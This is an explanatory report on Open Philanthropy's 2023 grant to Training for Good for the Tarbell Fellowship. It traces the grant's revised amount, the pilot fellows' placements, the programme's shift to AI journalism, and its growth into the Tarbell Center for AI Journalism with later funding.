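# Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to Training for Good for the Tarbell Fellowship

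## Making the grant: who paid, how much and for what

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year programme that trains early-career journalists to cover artificial intelligence (AI) and pays them while they work in newsrooms. Training for Good, a small careers non-profit, launched it in 2022, and the first fellows began in March 2023. In September 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Training for Good to support the programme. Open Philanthropy first reported the amount as $575,000, but the published figure is now $999,000.

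### The funder and the recipient

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The phrase "recommended a grant" reflects a division of labour in which Open Philanthropy looked for and assessed projects, and Good Ventures acted on its advice. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Good Ventures lists the Tarbell grant among its own, so the money very probably came from Tuna and Moskovitz, though neither organisation names the legal entity that paid it.

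Steve Thompson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Cillian Crosson founded Training for Good in 2021 through Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* records a seed grant of $175,000. The founders spent their first year trying out short programmes, including a salary negotiation course, a grantmaking course and a contest in which teams criticised important ideas in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. In November 2022 Training for Good announced that it had dropped all of these except the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which had placed seven people in European think tanks. The founders wanted to see whether the same model would work in other careers that are hard to enter, and chose journalism.

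Open Philanthropy paid for reporters under what it calls capacity building, or field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem. The problem here was global catastrophic risk, which Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* defines as risk that could endanger billions of people, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. The team behind this work was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy describes the team's task as finding and supporting people who "are or could eventually become helpful partners, critics, and grantees", and of those roles, a reporter fits "critics" best.

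Training for Good made the case for journalism more directly. In *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, Crosson, posting as Cillian_ (2023), argued that people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI neglect journalism as a career. He thought journalists could lead the public debate, draw attention to particular policy proposals and safety standards, and hold the big AI companies to account. Training for Good expected to move two to four journalists into full-time jobs at major outlets in 2023, and Charity Entrepreneurship also hoped they would encourage "the adoption of effective regulation". This policy goal is in some tension with the independence that newsrooms expect of their staff. Open Philanthropy did not publish its own argument for this grant, so readers can only infer how much of Training for Good's reasoning it shared. It does seem open to funding other media work, since Coefficient Giving's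 call for applications, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, includes media and communications among the projects it will consider.

### What the money was for

Good Ventures' brief public entry for the grant, *Training for Good*, gives the award date as September 2023 and the focus area as growing and empowering the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks. The money was for additional support of the fellowship, general operating support for Training for Good, and an extension for one current fellow.

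General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work. Training for Good also ran the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, so it could properly have spent part of the grant on placing people in Brussels think tanks, or on staff. In August 2023 it was advertising for an AI programme lead, at $40,000 to $60,000 a year, who would teach in both fellowships, and for an operations associate who would help it obtain charitable status. Both jobs were to start in October or as soon as possible. No document ties the grant to these posts, but general support is meant to cover costs of this kind.

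Of the three purposes, only the extension definitely concerns someone from the pilot cohort, the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy did not name the fellow or say how long the extra time was or what it cost. It also did not divide the total among the three purposes, so readers cannot work out from the public entry how much went to journalism.

### Two amounts for one grant

On 9 May 2024, Open Philanthropy's page for the grant listed the amount as $575,000. The entry that Good Ventures now displays lists $999,000, an increase of $424,000, or almost three-quarters, and a note at the bottom reads "The grant amount was updated in February 2025." The wording is otherwise the same.

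Neither organisation has explained the change, and the note does not make clear whether Training for Good received more money or somebody corrected the figure. Open Philanthropy's entry for a later award to the same organisation helps only a little. That entry, *Training for Good*, covers the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, has an award date of January 2025 and reports "two grants totaling $461,069". The Tarbell entry still describes a single grant. The January 2025 money has its own entry and purpose, so it does not account for the $424,000.

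Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in September 2023, published it as $575,000, and later changed the figure to $999,000. It is therefore unclear how much Training for Good had that September. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant data, lists $999,000 for that month, which matches Open Philanthropy's current entry but assumes that the whole sum dates from then.

Other foundations give more detail about their grants. The Ford Foundation, for example, funded a different programme of AI training for journalists, the Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series. Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* lists start and end dates and splits the $525,000 total into $275,000 approved in April 2024 and an increase of $250,000 in May 2025. A similar entry for the Tarbell grant would settle the question of the two amounts.

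### Whether the grant paid for the pilot

Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant mostly did not pay for the fellowship's pilot year, even though the pilot began in 2023. Training for Good took applications in September and October 2022 and planned to run the pilot from 1 March 2023 to 29 February 2024. The fellows were at least six months into the pilot by the time of the award.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the effective altruism movement, had backed the pilot earlier, giving Training for Good $593,334 in October 2022. Longterm Wiki describes this as a 12-month budget that covered the salaries of 4.5 full-time staff and stipends for trainees entering AI governance, journalism and other careers. The share meant for journalists is unknown because EA Funds' *Grants Database*, the public list of awards by this fund and its sister funds, is designed to hold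 only basic details. The Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation may also have contributed. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists it as a funder in 2023 but gives no amount.

Meanwhile, recruitment had begun for the second group of fellows, the 2024 cohort. fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for Tarbell Fellowship Programme 2023* (2023), dated 1 September 2023, concerns the 2024 cohort despite its title.

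| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2022 | Applications for the pilot close | Training for Good |
| October 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund grant for a 12-month budget | Longterm Wiki |
| 1 March 2023 | Pilot year begins | Training for Good |
| 1 September 2023 | Applications for the 2024 cohort are open | fundsforNGOs |
| September 2023 | Award date of the Open Philanthropy grant | Good Ventures |
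| 5 November 2023 | Final deadline for the 2024 cohort | Cillian_ |
| 29 February 2024 | Pilot year ends | Training for Good |
| March 2024 | Programme for the 2024 cohort begins | Cillian_ |

The size of the grant supports the same conclusion as the dates. Training for Good selected seven fellows for the pilot and offered stipends of at most $50,000 a year. Six months of stipends for all seven would have cost at most $175,000, less than a third of the lower figure for the grant.

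The wording of the entry also suggests that Open Philanthropy had in mind the 2024 round, which was about to recruit. The entry described the fellowship as a programme for those interested in "covering emerging technologies (especially artificial intelligence)". Training for Good advertised the 2024 round in almost exactly those words, according to a notice by Ogar (2023), *Tarbell Fellowship Program 2024 for Early-career Journalists (up to $50,000)*. It had advertised the pilot to journalists interested in subjects such as global poverty and existential risks.

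Some of the money probably did reach the pilot. If the EA Infrastructure Fund's 12-month budget started when the fund made the award, it ran out around October 2023, with almost five months of the pilot still to go. General support could pay the staff for those months. The fund was also poorly placed to repeat its grant. In their report on the fund's grantmaking, *June 2023*, Barnes and Zhang (2023) put its recommendations at about $11.3 million in 2022 but only $2.1 million in 2023 up to early June. They described the fund as significantly short of money after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. A second grant of $593,334 would have taken more than a quarter of that $2.1 million.

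The new grant did not cover the fellowship's whole budget for 2024. In a later appeal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for funders, the fellowship reported a funding gap of $405,000 for that year. About $305,000 was for operations and the rest of the fellowship's budget, and most of the remainder was for a conference in Oxford and a pilot scheme to help other journalists and experts publish articles on AI. According to the appeal, Training for Good's annual budget was more than $1 million, so $575,000 would have funded the whole organisation for about half a year.

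### Whether Open Philanthropy had paid before

The phrase "additional support" could mean that Open Philanthropy was adding to its own earlier funding or to what others had given. The evidence fits the second reading better. In October 2023, a month after the Tarbell award and under the same focus area, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for young people. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* includes the remark that this grant "follows Open Philanthropy's May 2023 support". The Tarbell entry has no such remark.

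Longterm Wiki lists no Open Philanthropy grant to Training for Good before September 2023. This alone is weak evidence that there was no earlier grant, because the list has gaps. For instance, it omits a $114,411 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which Barnes and Zhang discuss.

In August 2023 Training for Good said it had raised about $1 million since its founding. The seed grant, the two grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund and a $69,000 grant for the EU fellowship in July 2022 add up to roughly $952,000. If Open Philanthropy made an earlier grant, it was therefore probably small.

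In its profile of Training for Good, Charity Entrepreneurship reports that the organisation had raised $1,540,000 by January 2023, about 50% more than Training for Good itself reported seven months later. But Charity Entrepreneurship also mentions in the profile that applications for the 2024 programmes had recently opened, so at least part of the text dates from the second half of 2023. The total may be from then too, in which case it could include the new grant.

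The two funders were indirectly linked. Max Daniel, a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy, had chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy was adding two dollars to each dollar that other donors gave to the fund. The October 2022 award was still not an Open Philanthropy grant, but the people deciding on the second grant may well have known about it.

### What the funder left out

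Open Philanthropy did not publish the grant's term, its budget, the name of the person who investigated it or the reasons for making it. More has been published about the EA Infrastructure Fund's $114,411 grant to the same recipient. Barnes and Zhang name the investigator, Michelle Hutchinson, and give the reasons for the decision: three of the five people in an earlier round already had permanent jobs in EU policy, and the references were very good. They also report a worry that the fellowship would draw people to European policy who could have done more good in the United States, and say that the fund's managers disagreed about how serious it was. Their report contains no such account of the fund's larger grant, which covered journalism.

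In September 2023, Open Philanthropy could have known that three fellows were at TIME, one was at Coda and another was freelancing with the New Yorker. No outside evaluation of the fellowship existed yet; Training for Good had planned one for March 2024. In August 2023, Training for Good had cautioned that it was too soon for strong conclusions about its programmes, because a successful career change can take 18 months or more to show. What Open Philanthropy thought at the time is harder to establish.

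## Designing the fellowship and placing the fellows

Training for Good announced the Tarbell Fellowship in September 2022 as a year of full-time journalism on subjects "such as global poverty and existential risks". It is named after Ida Tarbell, the American reporter whose investigation of Standard Oil, published in McClure's Magazine from 1902, helped build public support for breaking up the company. AI was one of several possible subjects in the pilot, and of the five fellows whose placements Training for Good reported, only one mainly covered it. A year later Training for Good redesigned the programme to focus only on AI.

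### The pilot design

Training for Good aimed the pilot at people with up to five years' experience in journalism, but also welcomed mid-career professionals who wanted to move into the field. The most detailed description of the offer is in a notice on the listings site Opportunities for Africans. Training for Good expected stipends to range from $35,000 to $50,000, depending on a fellow's location and circumstances. Each fellow would have an experienced journalist as a mentor, who would call every fortnight, give critical feedback and introduce the fellow to useful contacts. The fellows would also meet online every week for training, talks and assignments. They had to attend only one part in person, a fortnight of workshops and networking in Oxford and London from 1 to 14 March 2023.

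Fellows did not need a newsroom's backing and could use the stipend to support a placement, freelance reporting or other journalism. The fellowship was not tied to any outlet, so fellows "must work hard to gain experience", according to *Tarbell Fellowship Opens for Early-Career Journalists*, a notice from the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda. The programme was officially remote, but Training for Good strongly encouraged fellows to move to an international journalism hub.

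### Choosing the fellows

NYU Journalism's *Tarbell Fellow* (2022), a job notice for the pilot, lists five selection stages. Candidates sent a CV, short answers and one to three writing samples. They then wrote a plan of the topics they would cover, recorded answers to interview questions, wrote a short article from a prompt and finally had a live interview. The full process would have taken up to eight and a half hours, including about six for the two written tasks.

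More than 950 people applied. Cillian_ reported that seven were successful, as did *EA Organization Updates* (2023), a round-up of news from effective altruism groups for October. But in its Manifund appeal, from around the end of 2023, Tarbell reported choosing "5 full-time fellows" from the same pool.

The word "full-time" may explain the difference between the two figures. Two of the seven fellows could have dropped out, or they could have been part-time, although Training for Good had advertised the fellowship as full-time. Both counts come with the same list of five placements, and it is unclear who the other two fellows were or what they did. On either count, Training for Good accepted fewer than one in 130 applicants.

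### What the pilot fellows covered

Tarbell used only first names in its appeal and did not name the Coda fellow at all. The full names and subjects come mainly from author pages at TIME (*Anna Gordon*, *Mathias Hammer* and *Will Henshall*), Coda (*Avi Ackermann*) and the Center for Health Journalism (*Yasmin Rafiei*).

| Fellow | Placement | Main subjects | First reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
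| Anna Gordon | TIME | General news, some global health | Job at TIME |
| Mathias Hammer | TIME | Nuclear arms control, wars in Ukraine and Gaza | Job at Semafor |
| Will Henshall | TIME | AI | Philanthropic funding to cover risks from AI |
| Avi Ackermann | Coda | Unclear; earlier work on the Uyghur crisis | None reported |
| Yasmin Rafiei | Freelance, New Yorker | Health care and social welfare | New Yorker feature in progress |

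Some of these identifications are firmer than others. Coda calls Ackermann a Tarbell Fellow, and the Center for Health Journalism lists an Ida Tarbell fellowship among Rafiei's. *Anna Gordon*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org, describes Gordon as a Tarbell Fellow chosen from 950 applicants. TIME's profiles of Hammer and Henshall do not mention the fellowship, but their names, employer and subjects match Tarbell's account closely enough to leave little doubt.

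Henshall was the only one of the five with AI as a main beat. Even if both unidentified fellows also specialised in it, that would make three out of seven. None of Hammer's 15 TIME stories from late September to mid-December 2023 was about AI. Gordon's first 16 stories for the magazine included only one about AI, a piece with a shared byline on the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act in June 2023. TIME lists 20 more stories by her from April and May 2024. Two were about AI, one on protesters demanding a pause in its development and the other on a singer who had made a deepfake of herself.

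The pilot could still have succeeded on its own terms, since Training for Good had recruited people to cover a range of global problems. Hammer's reporting on the collapse of arms control treaties covered an existential risk in the usual sense. Gordon's early work included stories on tuberculosis drugs, malaria and the debts of poor countries, but she also wrote about the Titan submersible, a basketball player and a diamond that India's prime minister gave to Jill Biden. Tarbell expected Gordon to cover global development across her career, but by spring 2024 she was mostly writing general news.

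The first two hires were encouraging, though they would put Training for Good at the bottom of its target range of two to four for 2023. Gordon's is the clearer case, because TIME describes her as a former reporter in its London bureau. Hammer's new post may have been another fellowship, because Semafor's page *Mathias Hammer* gives his title as "Newsroom Fellow" above stories that run into July 2025.

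Tarbell also credited Rafiei with a 2022 article on nursing homes that it thought likely to lead to major legislative change. That article came out before the fellowship began, so it was not a result of the fellowship. During the fellowship, she worked on a New Yorker feature about domestic violence, which she had not yet published when Tarbell wrote its appeal.

### From selection to print: Will Henshall

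Henshall's year best illustrates what the programme later set out to do. He was one of the few Training for Good picked from the 950, and he joined TIME as an editorial fellow covering technology, with a focus on AI. Around the end of 2023, Tarbell reported that he had received philanthropic funding for his journalism and would cover risks from AI.

TIME lists 20 stories by Henshall from 5 February to 2 May 2024, and at least 13 are about AI. Several dealt with the questions of policy and accountability that Crosson had argued journalists should take up. On 21 March he reported that governments and companies were relying on safety tests that were far from ready. On 1 April he covered an agreement between the United States and Britain to test AI systems together, and at the end of April he wrote about how large technology companies dominated AI lobbying in Washington. In the same three months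 he wrote two guides to the solar eclipse and an article on tipping.

Henshall is also the most likely recipient of the extension that Good Ventures lists among the grant's purposes. He was still publishing as an editorial fellow two months after the pilot was due to end. Gordon and Hammer had found jobs, and Henshall's reporting on AI risk would have suited a funder whose focus in this grant was global catastrophic risk.

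This is not proof. Another donor could have funded Henshall. TIME also gave the title "editorial fellow" to other people, including Gordon, so the title does not establish who was paying Henshall in the spring. Rafiei still had a long investigation to finish, which would have been an obvious use for more time.

### The 2024 design

Training for Good kept the basic shape of the programme for its second group and changed most of what was inside it.

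| Feature | Pilot | 2024 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Global problems, including poverty and existential risks | AI only |
| Training | Weekly online sessions through the year | Eight-week online course on AI, about ten hours a week, before the placement |
| Work | Placement, freelancing or other journalism | Nine-month newsroom placement |
| Finding an outlet | Mostly up to the fellow | Programme matches fellows with outlets |
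| Mentor | Fortnightly calls | Absent from the final announcement |
| Stipend | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000, for the length of the placement |
| In person | Two weeks in Oxford and London | Two weeks in Oxford and London |
| Dates | March 2023 to February 2024 | March 2024 to March 2025 |

For the pilot, Training for Good had looked for people who were "ambitious for impact", meaning committed to improving the world. For 2024 it replaced this criterion with AI expertise and kept the other four, which were a passion for journalism, excellent writing, persistence and an open mind. It expected many of the new fellows to come from technology journalism, machine learning research or AI governance.

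The early notices for the round contain parts of both designs. On 1 September 2023, fundsforNGOs announced that the programme would take only fellows who wanted to cover AI, but also listed factory farming and preventable diseases among the problems of interest. A later notice on Opportunities for Africans promised a newsroom placement but repeated the pilot's advice that stipends could support freelancing. Both notices gave the fellowship's dates as January to December 2024. Training for Good then moved the start to March, while the application deadline moved from 1 October to 15 October and then to 5 November. Tarbell planned to choose the cohort in early January and settle the placements by March, so the original start date would have left no time to match fellows with newsrooms.

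Crosson argued that the fellowship should concentrate on AI because its risks received far less attention than they deserved. Timing probably mattered too. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven weeks after applications for the pilot closed, so this was the first round that Training for Good could plan around the surge of public interest in AI. The notice of 1 September shows that Training for Good had settled on AI no later than the month of Open Philanthropy's award. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy had encouraged the choice.

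### What the changes gained and cost

The standard placement partly formalised existing practice. Four of the five pilot fellows with known arrangements had worked in newsrooms, and Tarbell said it had placed them there, despite the earlier warning that fellows would have to find their own way. A beginner on a placement gets editors, regular deadlines and a large readership, and also publishes more articles. Hammer published 15 in 11 weeks, while Rafiei was working towards a single long feature.

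Fellows placed in newsrooms have less control over what they cover. An editor with a breaking story will give it to whoever is free, which is presumably why Henshall wrote about eclipses. Freelancers can stay with one investigation for months, though they have to sell it and have no colleagues to learn from. To limit unrelated assignments, Tarbell planned placements for 2024 in which fellows would mainly cover AI, probably on a technology or politics desk. It arranged each placement around the fellow's skills and the outlet's needs, so the outlets had a large say in where fellows went.

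Choosing fellows for their knowledge of AI assumes that reporting is easier to teach. That is reasonable for a technical subject, where a reporter who cannot follow a safety test has to rely on the company that ran it. The eight-week course took ten hours a week, and its roughly 80 hours were divided between the technical basics and governance. That was too little time to teach fellows the subject by itself, so they needed to know most of it when they were selected. A host newsroom might therefore receive someone who knew the field well but had never written to a daily deadline, and who had only nine months to learn how and to build up sources.

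Specialising also excluded some good candidates. Hammer's work on nuclear weapons and Rafiei's on health care were well within the pilot's aims, but neither subject would have qualified in 2024.

The timetable was easier on fellows than the pilot's. Tarbell planned to run the online course from March to May 2024, the Oxford fortnight from 17 to 28 June and the placements from July 2024 to March 2025. Fellows could fit the course's ten hours a week around another job, which mattered because the stipend covered only the placement. Tarbell described the stipend in the appeal as "up to $50,000 pro rata". If that was an annual rate, a fellow would have received at most $37,500 for nine months.

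A stipend from the programme makes it much easier to place fellows, since an editor can try out an AI reporter without finding a salary. But because the reporter is free, the placement doesn't show how much the newsroom values the beat. Who pays the reporter afterwards is a better test, and the pilot's results on it were a little awkward for a programme about to specialise in AI. TIME hired Gordon, who mostly wrote general news, and Semafor took on Hammer, who covered security, while Henshall, the AI reporter, continued on philanthropic money. Three people are too few to support a general conclusion, and Henshall may have preferred the freedom that a grant gave him.

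In its appeal, Tarbell estimated a 60% chance that in five years at least one of five fellows from 2024 would be working at a major newsroom and devoting at least a fifth of their writing to AI. If the fellows' chances were independent, that is about a one in six chance per person.

### The 2024 cohort

Tarbell planned for five fellows in 2024. On a later donation page, it listed that year's placements as "MIT Tech Review, The Information, TIME, and many others". Five placements would leave only two others, so the final group was probably larger, though the page doesn't give the number.

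Tharin Pillay, an editorial fellow at TIME, was very probably a member of the 2024 group. TIME's *Tharin Pillay* describes him as "currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship" but doesn't give his year. TIME credits him with 46 articles, of which the latest 15 run from 23 October 2025 to 15 June 2026. The next cohort's placements were to begin in September 2025. If he had started then, he would have had to write the other 31 articles in under eight weeks and then slow to about two a month, so it is much more likely that he arrived with the 2024 group. He would then have stayed well beyond nine months, which is possible because the Tarbell Fellowship said in its announcement for 2025 that it was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months.

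Pillay's recent work is much closer to a single beat than anything from the pilot. Of those 15 articles, 14 are about AI, including pieces on chatbots' personalities, a bill to keep minors from using AI companions, and why advanced models struggle to play Pokémon. The other is an interview with the head of YouTube.

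## Separating the fellowship from Training for Good

Training for Good began to split in two while it was still choosing its 2024 fellows. Late in 2023 it announced that its EU Tech Policy Fellowship would become the core of a new organisation called Talos. The journalism programme became Tarbell, which at first had its own budget but was not a separate legal entity. It is now the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American charity with about 12 staff, and most of its recorded income has come from Open Philanthropy.

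### Two organisations from one

Training for Good announced the split in a job advert. It was looking for an executive director for Talos, at €70,000 to €90,000 a year, and for somebody to run the EU fellowship. About 30 people had been through that fellowship since 2021. Training for Good thought the programme was working well and had decided to run it twice a year, with more than 30 fellows in 2024. It could also imagine Talos moving into career advice, events for policymakers or in-house research, and it wanted the director to be free to choose among these.

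Those are reasons for giving the EU programme its own management, but the advert did not include any explanation of what the journalism programme would gain. One likely benefit is that editors could take a reporter from Tarbell without dealing with an organisation that also trained people for jobs in AI policy, a subject the reporter might cover. This is an inference, and the growth of the two programmes could be enough to explain the split.

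Training for Good also wrote in the advert that Open Philanthropy was its main funder and that it had enough money for the EU fellowship until about December 2024. The only Open Philanthropy grant to it on record at that point was the 2023 grant for the Tarbell Fellowship, which included general support. Unless Open Philanthropy had made another grant without publishing it, some of the 2023 money was probably helping to pay for the EU fellowship. In January 2025, just as the earlier money was due to run out, Open Philanthropy awarded $461,069 in grants for the EU fellowship itself, to cover two cohorts and, again, general support for Training for Good.

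Cillian Crosson had a leading role in all three organisations. He co-founded Training for Good in 2021, started the Tarbell Fellowship there in 2022 and was the contact for people applying to run Talos. He then became Talos's interim executive director himself, according to Conrad's Manifund appeal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, which says he was leaving to concentrate on Tarbell. Talos had therefore either failed to fill the director's job or lost whoever took it. The appeal is undated, but Talos planned to hire a new chief executive in 2025, so it probably dates from around the start of that year.

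Conrad put the 2024 budgets of Talos and Tarbell at more than $1.5 million each. Before the split, Training for Good had reported a total annual budget of more than $1 million.

Conrad also described Talos as "formerly Training for Good", which suggests the old organisation had been renamed, although the advert had presented Talos as a spin-off. Meanwhile, Tarbell was raising money under the name Training for Good.

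### From sponsored project to charity

On an early donation page, Tarbell gave its legal name as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA means "doing business as"). Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland, was Tarbell's fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project with no charitable status of its own.

Under this kind of arrangement, the donor legally gives to the sponsor, which must ensure that the project spends the money on charitable purposes and usually keeps a small percentage as a fee. Gifts to the sponsor can be tax-deductible in the United States, so Tarbell could accept deductible donations without first setting up a charity. This suited Tarbell, whose parent organisation had still been seeking charitable status in 2023, but it gave up some control because a sponsor has the final legal say over money it holds.

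On a later donation page, the Tarbell Center describes itself as an independent public charity named "The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc." It has its own federal tax number. Such a charity can employ people, sign contracts and receive tax-deductible gifts in its own name. Its own board is responsible for how it spends those gifts, and it must file a public tax return each year.

Neither donation page has a date, so we know only roughly when Tarbell incorporated, received its tax status and took its new name. The sponsored page lists placements for 2024, so Tarbell was still using the sponsor that year or later. The Tarbell Center's account on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates from January 2025, but this is weak evidence for when the name changed because users can rename their accounts. By 17 September 2025, Tarbell was sending donors from Manifund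 to its main fundraiser, which appears to be the one on the independent charity's page. The legal change therefore probably happened between early 2024 and September 2025. Tarbell's certificate of incorporation and its letter from the tax authorities would settle the dates.

Tarbell was working as a separate organisation before then. In 2024 it had its own name, budget and programmes, but its donors were legally giving to a trust in Maryland, and Crosson was still running Talos around the end of the year.

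### Later grants from the same funder

Open Philanthropy kept funding the fellowship through these changes. In November 2024 it recommended $816,000, roughly half of the annual budget Conrad reported for Tarbell. In its entry for that grant, it describes the fellowship as the project that "later became Tarbell", so it evidently saw the new organisation as a continuation of the old programme. In August 2025 it recommended another $2,888,000. The three grants total $4,703,000, counting the 2023 grant at its current figure of $999,000.

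Trace, a database of AI safety grants that Manifund compiles from public sources, has a much higher total. In October 2026 it listed $25,993,457 in grants to Tarbell from 11 funders. Five grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made up $23,100,930 of this, or 89%.

Some of the money in Trace's total did not go to Tarbell itself. The total includes the EA Infrastructure Fund's 2022 grant to Training for Good, which was only partly for journalism, and very probably the 2023 grant. It may also include the money for the EU fellowship, though that would account for only $461,069. In any case, about $18 million of the total is from one or two other grants, for which Trace is the only known source.

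Some evidence suggests that most of this $18 million is real. In September 2025 Tarbell was trying to raise another $6.4 million for its 2026 plans, including $500,000 for trial grants to newsrooms. A year later it promised $10 million for newsroom grants alone, which would be hard to explain without a large new donation. The scale on Trace's chart of yearly income runs to $20 million, which suggests that most of the money arrived in a single year, probably 2026.

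Trace also lists six donations through Manifund totaling $28,650. Tarbell returned this sum in September 2026 because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, the former head of the trading firm linked to FTX.

The share that comes from one funder depends on which of these amounts are counted.

| What is counted | Coefficient Giving | Other funders | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
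| Everything in Trace | $23.10 million | $2.89 million | 89% |
| Excluding the 2022 and 2023 grants to Training for Good and the returned donations | $22.10 million | $2.27 million | 91% |
| As in the row above, but with only the November 2024 and August 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving | $3.70 million | $2.27 million | 62% |

All three shares are probably a little too high, because Trace omits some donors. Civic Tech Field Guide lists seven donors missing from Trace, including ACX Grants and the Casey & Family Foundation, but gives no amounts. Together, those seven would need to have given about $20 million to bring the first share below half, and $1.4 million to bring the last below half.

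Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The second-largest donor listed in Trace is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has given $2.11 million in three grants, including $807,000 in September 2026.

### What Tarbell has become

The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in the 2024 cohort and 16 in 2025. Tarbell planned to take 20 in 2026, including five journalists with more than five years' experience.

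Fellows' pay has also risen. Pilot fellows could receive at most $50,000. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, the notice for the 2027–28 round, offers salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, will get $115,000 to $135,000. If the next cohort also has 20 members, paying them all the lowest salary would cost $1.5 million, about as much as Tarbell's budget for 2024.

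Fellows will also study full time from 7 June to 6 August 2027, while the 2024 course took about ten hours a week for eight weeks. The host newsrooms will interview candidates before Tarbell makes its final choice. In 2024, Tarbell planned to choose the fellows first and then find places for them.

Tarbell has also added residencies to its fellowship for beginners, paying senior journalists to spend several months on AI. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at the New York Times, had a six-month residency in 2024 and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, was a resident the same year and stayed on to run Transformer, Tarbell's own publication about AI. By September 2025 Transformer had more than 6,000 subscribers, and Tarbell wanted to reach 40,000 with a team of five.

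Reporting grants fund individual stories. They initially ranged from $1,000 to $15,000, and Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in 2025. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) gives an upper limit of $20,000 for the round that closed in July 2026, which was open to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world.

Tarbell's targets have grown along with its programmes. While it still had a fiscal sponsor, it aimed to support 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029. By September 2025 the target was 10,000 by 2030.

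The biggest change came in October 2026, when Tarbell announced a fund for newsrooms themselves. Semafor first reported it in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). According to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), Tarbell aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027, and the money can pay for new reporting teams, investigative units, new media companies or series. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026.

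The first two grants both involve NPR, the American public broadcaster. *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR, receives $480,000, and NPR's Power and Influence team receives $250,000. Together they exceed the $500,000 that Tarbell had planned for the whole trial, and the grant for the show is nearly as large as the $575,000 that Open Philanthropy first reported for the Tarbell Fellowship in 2023.

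*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few may reach several million. It also says Tarbell gave about $400,000 over the previous four years. This is probably too low, since Tarbell itself put its reporting grants at $400,000 a year in 2025.

### Legal independence and financial dependence

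As a charity with its own board, Tarbell can decide whom to hire, which newsrooms to fund and which gifts to refuse. It returned the Manifund donations, for example, but these were only about 0.1% of the income in Trace, so they were easier to refuse than money from Coefficient Giving would be.

Tarbell has tried to find other donors. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes his grants, offered to match up to $200,000 in donations from the public. Tarbell's main fundraiser has a goal of $400,000 and shows $42,428 raised. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500 through Manifund, objected to both matching campaigns and "trying very hard for non-OP dollars" (money from anyone but Open Philanthropy), and compared them to a tragedy of the commons. His argument makes sense for donors who share a goal and don't want charities to spend their time competing for the same gifts,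 but it is weaker for a journalism charity, which has a particular reason not to rely on one source.

American tax law gives Tarbell another reason to look for more donors. A charity funded by donations must normally show that at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public, although new charities get a grace period. Gifts from any one donor generally count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, unless the donor is a government body or a publicly supported charity. The effect on Tarbell therefore depends partly on which legal entity pays Coefficient Giving's grants, and Coefficient Giving did not name one for the 2023 grant.

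Tarbell has also promised to give newsrooms a large sum by the end of 2027. All the other funders in Trace have given Tarbell and Training for Good a total of $2.9 million since 2022, less than a third of that sum.

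## Judging the results and protecting newsroom independence

Tarbell's reliance on one donor with strong views about AI would matter less if its fellows reported accurately and their editors kept control of the coverage. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Tarbell or from people with a stake in the debate. Neither Training for Good nor Tarbell appears to have published the outside evaluation planned for March 2024.

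### Placements, jobs and stories

| Measure | Published evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows placed | 25 placements by September 2025 | No split by year |
| Journalism jobs afterwards | 42% of full-time alumni | No comparison group |
| Stories published | Selected examples and future targets | No total |
| Accuracy | Impressions of people the fellows interviewed | No independent check |
| Effect on policy or companies | A few anecdotes | No measurement |

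The Tarbell Center reported 25 placements for early-career journalists at "leading outlets". This is close to the total of 27 from adding the pilot's four known newsroom placements, seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The difference may be because a few fellows left early or because Tarbell didn't regard every host as a leading outlet. More than half of the placements belong to the 2025 cohort, which Tarbell recruited after Open Philanthropy had made another grant, so those placements are weak evidence of what the 2023 grant achieved.

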